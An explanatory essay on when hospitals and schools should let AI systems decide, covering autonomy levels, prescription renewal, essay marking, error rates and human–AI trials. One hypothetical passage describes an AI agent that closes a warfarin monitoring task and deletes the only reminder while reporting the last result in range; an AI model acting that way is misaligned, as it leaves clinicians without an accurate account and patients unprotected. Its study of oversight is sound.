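# Whether and when to hand decisions to machines in hospitals and schools

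## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it act on a class of cases without a person approving each one. Hospitals and schools have long used software that gives advice, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a list of pupils whose attendance has dropped, but a clinician or teacher still decides what to do. Developers now also build systems that can renew a prescription, clear a mammogram or mark an essay on their own. The two uses differ in decision authority, which is the standing to settle a case so that action follows. A system may have a great deal of this authority or none, regardless of how well it performs the task.

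### Two ordinary decisions

People already hand the decision to refill a prescription to one another, in advance or within limits. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 4063*, a pharmacist may refill a prescription-only drug only if the prescriber authorizes it. The prescriber can do so when writing the original prescription, so a patient with refills left can collect them without the doctor reconsidering. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 4064* (2025) allows a pharmacist to refill the drug without authorization if the prescriber is unavailable and the pharmacist judges that stopping the drug might interrupt care and seriously harm the patient's well-being.

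When a prescription runs out of refills, someone has to judge whether the drug still suits the patient. In Utah, a chatbot has begun to make that judgment under a state waiver of the usual rules. Doctors were still reviewing every order when AP published *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If doctors stop reviewing orders, the patient may notice no difference, but no clinician will have considered that patient's case at the time of renewal. People will only have decided in advance which drugs and which answers qualify for renewal. If their rule overlooks something, such as a new kidney problem, the patient's protection depends on deferral, in which the machine passes the case to a person instead of deciding it.

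By contrast, under the California Legislature's *Education Code section 49066*, the teacher of a course determines the grade, and it is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetency. Before ordering a change, a school board must, as far as practicable, give the teacher a chance to explain the grade. Under the San Francisco Unified School District's *Grading Policy*, a family that objects writes to an assistant superintendent, who has 30 days to rule. The family can then appeal to the board of education.

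Strictly speaking, these rules cover course grades, and an essay mark is only part of one, but they depend on someone being able to give reasons for the grade. If software scores the essay and the score goes straight into the gradebook, the teacher formally keeps the authority, but part of the judgment behind the grade has come from the software. A teacher who then has to explain the grade must either cite the score or read the essay.

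### From advice to action

"Using AI" for a prescription renewal can mean that the machine tells the doctor that renewing looks safe and the doctor writes the order, that the machine fills in the order and the doctor approves it, or that the machine sends the order itself. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously "are not equivalent levels of agency". Clinicians seem to see a similar difference. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from delegating part of a workflow to it, although the interviewers' briefing had not drawn that distinction.

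Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation in 1978, and in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied such levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for medicine, A0 to A4. The examples in the table are invented, and the essay column applies the scale outside medicine, the setting it was designed for.

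| Level | Repeat prescription | Essay mark |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the doctor recent blood results and refill dates | Shows the teacher earlier drafts and the word count |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends renewal; the doctor writes the order | Suggests a B; the teacher enters a mark |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order and holds it until the doctor approves | Enters a B and hides it from the pupil until the teacher confirms |
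| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends renewals that meet set conditions; passes the rest to a doctor | Releases marks that meet set conditions; passes the rest to the teacher |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment for months, changing doses and tests as results arrive | Runs a pupil's writing course, changing tasks and standards as work arrives |

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on this scale. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2. Beyond it, the machine produces something that can take effect as it stands, and a person must first give explicit, informed authorization for that particular case. A person decides on both sides of the boundary, but the work of deciding changes. A doctor who agrees with advice still has to write the order, which forces some attention to the patient. If the machine has already prepared the order, the doctor can approve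 it with a click, and disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing.

A person can approve a decision without having real control over it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 reports, argues that task execution, decision authority and accountability are separate. It also argues that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself demonstrate authority, because the person signing also needs adequate information, time, competence and independence, and a practical way to stop the process. If a clinic's doctors approve forty prepared orders between two appointments, its workflow may be A2 on paper but close to A3 in practice.

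The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the machine begins to act without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". The Californian doctor who authorizes refills in advance has named the patient and the drug, so that authorization is case-specific but not contemporaneous. At A3 the authorization need not be either, because the hospital has approved a kind of case and the machine decides which patients belong to it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its critical transition at much the same point, where the system moves from advisory support to delegated execution.

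Two hospitals that agree about where the line falls may still classify the same workflow differently. Liu and Liu say their worked cases illustrate the reasoning but do not establish its reliability, and they call for independent tests of whether classifiers agree. They also do not assume that every task should move up the scale, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

There is also some disagreement over whether a machine can hold authority at all. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) holds that AI outputs carry no independent clinical authority and cannot by themselves commit a patient to action. Yet its four-tier scheme lets a system initiate follow-up appointments within rules set by the institution, while physicians keep control of final diagnosis and chemotherapy dosing. These positions are consistent if the authority to initiate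 appointments belongs to the institution and the machine only exercises it. On that reading, a delegated decision still belongs to a person or institution, though one that may be far removed from the patient.

### Why a product has no level

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task paired with an action, within the workflow where it is deployed. The same renewal software is at A2 while a doctor must approve each order and at A3 once the clinic removes that step, even though the code hasn't changed. One product can also work at two levels. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes a plan in which the Utah chatbot would send some renewals straight to the pharmacy and escalate others to a doctor. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes this split as a deliberate design, in which the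 algorithm acts alone for some patients and supports the clinician with the others.

The right level can also change for a single patient. Pan and colleagues would move a task to a more restrictive tier when the patient becomes unstable, the data are incomplete or an error would be hard to reverse. In *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, Liu and Liu (2026) go further and treat authority as a state that switches during care between delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only and human control.

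In one hypothetical case, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin is travelling when a blood test falls due. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, an AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, the test is still due and nobody is responsible for getting it done. The permission that made sense when the clinician approved the protocol no longer does.

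The level is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for people joining a trial. Software could write both with equal autonomy, but an error in the second would matter far more. A hospital therefore learns rather little from a vendor's statement that its product "is A2" until it knows which action the product takes, for which patients, and who approves it. The American Medical Association's non-binding guidance of October 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a provider first identifies the function, the patients and the setting, then weighs the evidence and the consequences of failure, and only then defines what the AI may do.

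### Authority in a classroom

Schools have no equally developed scale, but they have a method for finding out who decides. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) defines agency as where decision-making authority lies, meaning who can initiate, veto or override an action. Its Agency Allocation Framework has five steps and no levels. An analyst specifies the decision, identifies who takes part in it and with what authority, describes how the system arranges the options, states what counts as evidence and who answers for errors, and sets the period over which to judge the consequences.

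They discuss a pupil who gets stuck on a problem in tutoring software and can ask for a hint, try again or give up. The software determines when hints are available, how many attempts the pupil gets and whether help appears unasked. A teacher or a school policy may also limit the use of hints. In Liu and Liu's terms, a hint button that the pupil may ignore resembles A1. A hint that opens by itself after repeated errors is nearer A3, because the software has decided that the pupil needs help. A prominent button falls somewhere in between and does not fit any of the five levels well, because the pupil can still choose but the design encourages one choice.

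The same three verbs clarify the essay example. Suppose software posts marks overnight and the teacher can change them in the morning. The teacher can override a mark but can't veto it, because the pupil has already seen it. At A2, the teacher could have vetoed or overridden the mark.

Classrooms also raise a question of learning that the medical scale leaves out. Judging when to ask for help is part of what pupils are at school to learn, whereas nobody expects patients to get better at renewing prescriptions. Borchers and colleagues therefore emphasize the last step. Automatic hints may look successful over a single exercise, because pupils make fewer errors and finish more problems, but over a year they may leave pupils with less practice at noticing that they are stuck. The position paper offers one illustrative example and does not establish that this happens. It lists agreement between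 analysts among the things still to be tested.

### Counting errors

Whether to give a machine more authority depends partly on how often it is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests. A panel of doctors later reviews them all and concludes that 50 needed a doctor's attention before renewal. The clinic uses the panel's verdict as the ground truth, the answer against which it scores the machine. The machine had flagged 135 requests, including 40 of those 50.

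| | Needed a doctor | Did not need a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Machine flagged it | 40 | 95 (false positives) |
| Machine did not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a flag that got one, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that the machine correctly left unflagged, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. Overall accuracy, at 89.5%, is the least useful of the three figures, because a machine that renewed every case would score 95% and flag none of the 50 cases that needed it. El Arab and colleagues point to the same weakness in a study of a frailty classifier, where 73% of the patients counted as frail, so calling everyone frail would have been 73% accurate.

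The effect of the errors depends on the level of delegation. At A2 a doctor has a chance to catch the ten missed cases, but at A3 those ten patients receive a drug that a doctor should have reconsidered. The false positives take up doctors' time, since doctors at this clinic would open 135 flagged requests to find the 40 that needed their review.

Many systems also attach a probability to each case. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs. If the machine gives 200 requests a 10% chance of needing a doctor, about 20 of them should need one. If 60 do, the real risk is 30%, and a clinic that lets the machine renew everything below 15% is renewing these requests at twice the limit it set. Calibration alone does not make a machine useful. One that assigned 5% to each of the 1,000 requests would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the 50 that need a doctor.

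### Three questions about any delegation

Saved time is the benefit usually cited when an institution automates a decision, and it is easy to overstate. El Arab and colleagues found that the nursing reports commonly presented human review as a safeguard but rarely measured the work it involved. They also found no proof that any system reduced nurses' workload over a whole episode of care. The losses from automation are even harder to count, because they include things that a doctor or teacher would have noticed while doing something else.

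Handing a decision to a machine also means deciding how often people should review its work. Every flag, alert and request for approval adds to the query burden, which is the time and attention people spend answering. If the machine is set to request approval for everything, people end up doing the work themselves, but without any such requests its errors are left for somebody to discover later. Giving people more to decide does not reliably help them either. Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-directed programming course in which learners with more choice and more information were more engaged and motivated but learned no more. The experimenters attributed this to the burden of the extra decisions.

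Handing a decision to a machine also means choosing whose values it applies. Its builders give it an objective, the quantity it is meant to predict or improve, and that objective determines what counts as success. According to Borchers and colleagues, degree-planning software may let students enter their own goals while hiding in its logic which risks are acceptable and which paths are excluded, and these hidden choices can reflect a university's interest in moving students through. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people must set the central aims, grounded in social ethics and the common good, but this does not settle which people should set them. A patient who fears running out of tablets and a doctor who wants a blood test first would set different thresholds for approving the same refill.

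## Whether a decision should be handed over at all

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the doctor or teacher it would replace, there may be good reasons for a person to keep the decision, and lawmakers often act as if there are. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) describes it as a puzzle that new laws in the European Union and the United States insist more strongly on a human in the loop as the stakes rise, even in fields such as health care and transport, where there is significant evidence that automation works. This is puzzling only if accuracy is most of what matters, and many objections to delegation have little to do with accuracy.

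Two invented cases can help test these objections. A hospital lets software clear mammograms, so a woman whose scan looks normal gets a letter without any radiologist having seen the images. A secondary school lets software choose which pupils enter the advanced mathematics class. In both cases, the software makes mistakes less often than the people who used to decide. This is true of only some real systems, but assuming it here shows which objections still apply when the software is more accurate.

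### What delegation offers

Suppose radiologists miss 20 cancers in every 10,000 screenings and the software misses 15. Keeping the radiologists would then leave five more women with an undetected cancer, and anyone who defends keeping them has to explain what benefit those women get in return.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues on similar grounds against a general right to have a person decide. Huq, a law professor, considers only decisions by the state, such as those on welfare and bail. Huq concludes that where people and machine-learning tools can do the same task, the tools will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives. Adding a person may not help. In two studies Huq cites, probation officers who overrode a statistical risk score made the predictions less accurate.

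People also decide similar cases differently from one another. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This example is weaker than the one about probation, because there is no correct sentence to compare a judge's decision with, and Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove an arrangement is flawed. The same could happen in a school. If one maths teacher admits any pupil who is keen and another wants a string of high marks, a pupil's chances depend on which teacher they have.

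Machines can also make decisions where there are too few people to make them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A hospital short of radiologists should compare the software with the service its patients get now, which may involve waiting weeks for a tired radiologist to read a scan.

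In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the premise, common in arguments for handing decisions to machines, that human decisions are so flawed that machines will be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This claim needs to be more specific, because deciding to stop a patient's treatment plainly involves such considerations more than reading a mammogram does.

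### Who answers for a mistake

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone has been harmed but it seems unfair to blame anyone in particular. This can happen when software that learned from data misses a cancer. If a radiologist had missed it, the patient would know whom to ask, but the software's developers may reply that they couldn't have predicted the error, and the hospital's staff may reply that they never saw the scan.

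Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that putting a person back into the process isn't enough, because a person can be in the loop without having real control. Approving prepared orders by the dozen has the same problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for human control, which they developed for autonomous weapons and extend to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

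The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It gave good results, but only by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The school's software could fail similarly if it learned that pupils from one primary school tend to do well and admitted them for having gone there, though it might still be more accurate overall than the teachers.

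The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a medical director who approves the mammogram software without asking how it performs on dense breast tissue can be responsible for a cancer it misses two years later. On this account, a hospital can delegate the decision and still be answerable for it, as long as somebody with the knowledge and power to check the system has taken on that duty.

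This seems a good reply about blame, but it leaves out the need to explain individual decisions. The medical director can explain why the hospital trusted the software, and a head teacher can do the same for the school, but both may be unable to tell a particular family why the software turned their daughter down.

### Reasons and a chance to object

Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Her story suggests that people need a human who will listen, because they often know things about their own case that are not in the record.

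Huq is unconvinced, because officials often give no reasons either, and a defendant may find a courtroom as baffling as an algorithm. Where the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, a new fact may not change the decision. Appeals also introduce errors, since people with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case, and the reviewer can't easily tell honest claims from false ones. Huq would rather correct the system for everyone than individual decisions one at a time, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". "Well-calibrated" here covers more than statistical calibration. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality.

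*A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the technology has advanced since then. Huq had in mind tools that predict an outcome from recorded facts. A language model can read a parent's letter, so a machine can now process some objections that once needed a human reader, though the parent may not accept its answer.

Whether a decision should be handed over depends largely on what kind of human involvement people are asking for. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of proposals for such a right, distinguishes three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from some kinds of decision altogether.

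A right to contest decisions suits the school rather well, because a pupil who misses out on the advanced class knows at once, the family can explain what the software overlooked, and the school can move the pupil within a week. To keep articulate parents from taking all the spare places, the school could also review every pupil who fell just short, without waiting for a complaint. Huq is sceptical even of appeals limited to such borderline cases, partly because of the harm done by reversing correct decisions. That harm may be a violent crime in a bail case, but in the school it is a pupil struggling for a few weeks before moving back.

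The same right is nearly useless to a woman whose cancer the software has missed. She receives an all-clear letter, so she has no reason to contest the result. Only people who check cleared scans, either before the letters go out or in regular audits afterwards, can protect her. Huq favours audits too, so the disagreement is about errors that the person affected can see.

Even when a person makes the decision, the reasons may not be their own. Under the Nevada plan, the software drafts a recommendation with its own analysis, and a referee who agrees signs it. A referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. A referee who signs without revising is in the same position as the teacher whose essay marks come from software.

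### Care and teaching as relationships

A different objection is that some decisions should be made within a relationship. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that responsible medical action requires answering four questions that technical performance alone can't settle: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means here and now. They also distinguish a relationship between people from a patient's interaction with a machine.

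Reading a mammogram is mostly a question of fact. The woman has probably never met the radiologist, so she loses little human contact if software does the reading. Much more is at stake when a scan shows cancer and she has to choose between treatments, because the right choice depends partly on what she fears and what she is willing to go through. A hospital can let software clear normal scans and leave conversations about treatment to doctors.

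Judgement is harder to separate from encouragement in schools. A teacher who tells a hesitant pupil that she is ready for the advanced class is doing both, and the encouragement means something because the judgement is the teacher's own. If software chooses, the teacher can only pass on the decision. But a pupil who gets on badly with the teacher may well prefer the software. Huq makes a similar point about dignity. A person making the decision can humiliate people or take against them, whereas users of a therapy chatbot called Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The teacher's relationship with the pupil is a reason for the teacher to take part in the decision, but not a reason to decide alone.

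### One error repeated everywhere

Consistency counts in favour of delegation, but it also has a drawback. Creel and Hellman (2021) note in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one system can replace thousands of human deciders, each with their own criteria, "some good, some bad, and some arbitrary". They argue that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. The problem arises when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, operate in many settings, because the same person may then lose out arbitrarily again and again.

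A pupil whom one teacher underrates can try again next year with another. If every school in the district uses the same software, it may underrate her every year, and changing schools won't help. A woman with an unusual kind of tumour is worse off still, since screening software could clear her time after time while the tumour grows. These losses may fall more often on people who are already disadvantaged. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues expect algorithms to reinforce inequality because algorithms can recognise and exploit existing social patterns.

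A shared error is also easier to correct. Huq stresses that the managers of a machine system can reduce its bias centrally, whereas prejudiced teachers have to be corrected one by one. But somebody has to find the flaw first. One way people used to find flaws was by getting a second opinion that differed from the first, and uniform software removes that check. A hospital could restore it by having other readers check a sample of scans. Buying a second product may not help much if its developers built it on the same data.

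### If the machine never failed

The machines discussed so far make some errors. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which an AI executes every task perfectly once people have specified the goal, the constraints and its role. It chooses effective means, gets its facts right, avoids bias, danger and breaches of privacy, and can explain how its output follows from the goal. But it has no rightful authority to decide which purposes should govern, whose interests count, how much dependence on it is acceptable or who must answer for the result.

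Yao argues that people would still need five capacities:

- End-setting is the ability to choose and revise goals. Somebody would have to decide whether the mammogram software should report slow-growing tumours that will probably never harm the patient, or whether the advanced class is for the pupils with the highest predicted marks or for those who would gain most.
- Reason-giving is the ability to connect a result to considerations that the people affected can inspect and challenge.
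- Contestability gives those people a real path to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy.
- Refusal and revision, which Yao treats as a pair, mean being able to leave an automated process and rebuild it. A woman who can insist on a radiologist only by waiting an extra four months has no meaningful way to refuse.
- Participation matters where taking part forms people's judgement, as when junior doctors at a case conference see how uncertainty is handled by their seniors.

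Yao calls the erosion of these capacities "capacity dissolution". Unlike ordinary deskilling, it can happen while results improve and specialists keep their skills. The hospital's figures may improve every year even as fewer people there can explain a decision, challenge it or repair the process behind it.

Yao stipulates that the AI has no authority over ends, so the conclusion that people must set them is partly built in. The experiment won't persuade anyone who thinks a wise enough machine could choose good ends. Yao acknowledges this and calls the distinction the hinge of the argument. The experiment still counts against the common view that people need to stay involved only until the machines improve.

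Yao does not want people to keep every task, either. Preserving these capacities becomes urgent when the practice is consequential, when others treat the output as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and when affected people need a way to get reasons, refuse or seek a revision. Yao thinks an institution should ask, before it deploys a system, what people will stop learning if the system works. This review should be more thorough the higher the stakes are and the harder the change would be to reverse.

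### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to expert agencies, though they can't fully follow an agency's work and it may drift from its purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses American law on such agencies to consider when people may hand decisions about governing AI to AI systems. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and does not discuss hospitals or schools, but several of the lessons apply there too.

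Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. By that standard, a hospital board that tells its software to clear normal scans must also say how it weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. Caputo suggests that some matters may be best left undelegated. The Supreme Court has also decided that courts gave agencies too much autonomy by deferring to the agencies' own reading of the laws that empower them. By analogy, a school's placement software should not decide which pupils it has the authority to place.

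Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision is correct, so they check how the agency reached it. They ask whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones it made up later. A school could check placement software the same way, although it is hard to know whether the software's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Caputo thinks that inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually provide a better guarantee than human agencies do.

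Agencies must also notify the public of proposed rules and consider the comments they receive. This brings in local knowledge and makes the rules more legitimate. To do the same, the school would consult parents, pupils and teachers about the admission rule before the software applies it. Many families might gain more from this than from a right to complain afterwards, because they could argue about what the class is for.

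### What patients and the public want

For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) gathered interviews and long questionnaires from 20 people in the UK in late 2024. They sought out people at risk of exclusion, and 17 of the 20 placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. Among other things, participants considered a prototype triage system for emergency departments. The system questions patients, takes their vital signs and suggests possible conditions, and a practitioner then approves, amends or rejects the findings. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had concerns, which included threats to autonomy, alienation and a decline in standards of care. They thought regulators were mainly responsible for dealing with such harms.

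For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025), Alves, Alhussein and colleagues held online workshops that included 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six health professionals. Human oversight was one of five main themes, and human review was an essential part of it. The patients and professionals needed a basic understanding of AI to take part, and the researchers acknowledge that recruitment may have favoured people with a strong interest in it.

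Both samples are small, and the researchers chose them for their range of views, so they show what some people worry about but not how common the worries are. Both also concern medicine. Parents choose on behalf of their children, and teachers would be giving up part of their own job, so opinion in schools could be quite different.

Asking people whether they want human oversight also leaves out the accuracy they might lose by having it. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city dropped it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Residents had unusual reasons for distrust after the city's lead crisis, which limits how far the case generalises, but it suggests that accuracy may not be enough to win public consent.

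### Features of a decision that can be delegated

These arguments bear on some decisions much more heavily than on others, and five features account for a good deal of the difference.

| Feature | Counts for delegation | Counts against delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A person can undo the decision before it does much harm | The harm is permanent, or grows unnoticed |
| Verifiability | The institution can find out whether the decision was right | The outcome stays unknown, or people disagree about what would be right |
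| Time pressure | The answer must come faster than a person can give it | A person has time to consider the case |
| Dependence on personal values | Nearly everyone affected would want the same thing | The right answer depends on what this person cares about |
| Availability of appeal | The person affected can see an error and easily contest it | The person affected has no idea that anything is wrong |

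Time pressure can outweigh the other considerations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots defer by default in emergencies because there is no time to deliberate and the result of a mistake is about as irreversible as it could be. The pilot can still override the system, and has a duty to check beforehand that an override is possible. Neither reading a mammogram nor placing a student in a class is that urgent.

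The mammogram software's decisions are hard to appeal, and its mistakes are fairly hard to reverse because a missed cancer keeps growing. But the hospital can check its work by having radiologists reread a sample of cleared scans and by counting the cancers that appear before the next screening. In class placement, the family can see a mistake and the school can undo it. But the school can't easily find out whether the software was right to turn a pupil away, since she never takes the class.

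The school's decision also depends more on values, because what counts as a good choice depends on whom the class is meant to serve. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that have no measurable target or that call for ethical judgement. By that test, the school isn't ready to delegate until it has decided what the class is for. The hospital could reasonably delegate its clearances if the software is as accurate as assumed and the hospital pays for the audits. The school has better reason to let the software suggest a list and have a teacher decide.

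## Comparing clinicians, machines and the two together

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime after parole. The formulas did as well as the clinicians or better in almost every study. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

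A formula weighs the same facts the same way every time, unlike a tired or hurried person. But it doesn't account for anything outside its inputs. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will make his weekly trip to the cinema, in a week when the professor has broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. People who want a doctor to have the last word often have a case like this in mind, but someone who is free to overrule a formula may also do so without such a good reason. The probation officers whose overrides made risk scores less accurate seem to have done this.

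### What each comparison shows

To find out whether people help more than they harm, a study needs at least three arms, or groups doing the same task: people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine.

| Arms compared | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Person alone and person with machine | Whether the machine's advice helps the people who receive it |
| Person alone and machine alone | Whether the machine does the task better than the people it would replace |
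| Machine alone and person with machine | Whether a person's involvement improves the machine's decisions or makes them worse |

In an invented example, a clinic's doctors handle 84% of renewal requests correctly alone and 88% with advice from software. The clinic could reasonably buy the software on that evidence, but the evidence doesn't show whether the doctors improve on the software alone. If the software alone gets 93% right, involving the doctors adds five mistakes in every 100 requests, and if it gets 80% right, involving them prevents eight. A trial therefore needs three arms, with doctors alone, doctors with software, and software alone. A school choosing software to mark essays needs the same three arms, with teachers in place of doctors.

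*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, recommends that studies of medical tools compare clinicians, the tool, and the two together, and measure the effect on patients' outcomes where relevant. Few studies do all of this.

### A hundred experiments with all three arms

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

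The difference in performance is given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

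The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still much better than people alone (g = 0.74). The experiments therefore support giving doctors a good machine, but they also support the concern that doctors using it will do worse than the machine would alone.

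In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, all with the same design, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people who struggled with the hotel reviews could not reliably tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

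The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining people and machines reduced performance when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to improve it when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, though that improvement could have been chance. An intensive care study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, fits this pattern. Health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity, and an estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by a physician scored high, compared with 65% of explanations written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. Renewing a prescription or clearing a scan, however, is a choice between fixed options, the type of task in which combining the two reduced performance.

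The results behind these averages vary widely, and most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session and were never told which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. The combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions (g = 0.12) and slightly worse without feedback (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Feedback made a larger difference where people received the AI's explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

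No study in the collection varied only the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the gap. A lack of feedback is still a plausible reason that reviewers fail, because a doctor who approves renewals and never hears what happened to the patients cannot learn which of the software's mistakes to look for.

### Doctors and language models on written cases

Most of the medical evidence now concerns large language models, the kind of AI that is trained on huge amounts of text and used in chatbots. Researchers usually test them on vignettes, short written cases that describe a patient's history, examination and test results.

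An early trial prompted much of the current debate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in addition to their normal reference sources, and the others had only those sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored every part of it.

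The physicians' median score was 74% without access to GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The figure for GPT-4 alone comes from three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over the unaided physicians is 2 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4 also had some human help, because the researchers had refined its instructions over several attempts, while the physicians using it had to work out for themselves what to ask. Goh and colleagues thought that training physicians to use the model, or giving them ready-made instructions, might close part of the gap.

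Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to do that with the same six vignettes and the same scoring. They set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the others answered first and could then revise their answers.

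Doctors averaged 75% alone, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it, but its average comes from only 30 answers, so this doesn't establish that they were equal. The improvement since the earlier trial can't all be attributed to the redesigned software, because far fewer of these doctors were new to generative AI (8%, against 32% in the earlier trial, by Everett and colleagues' count).

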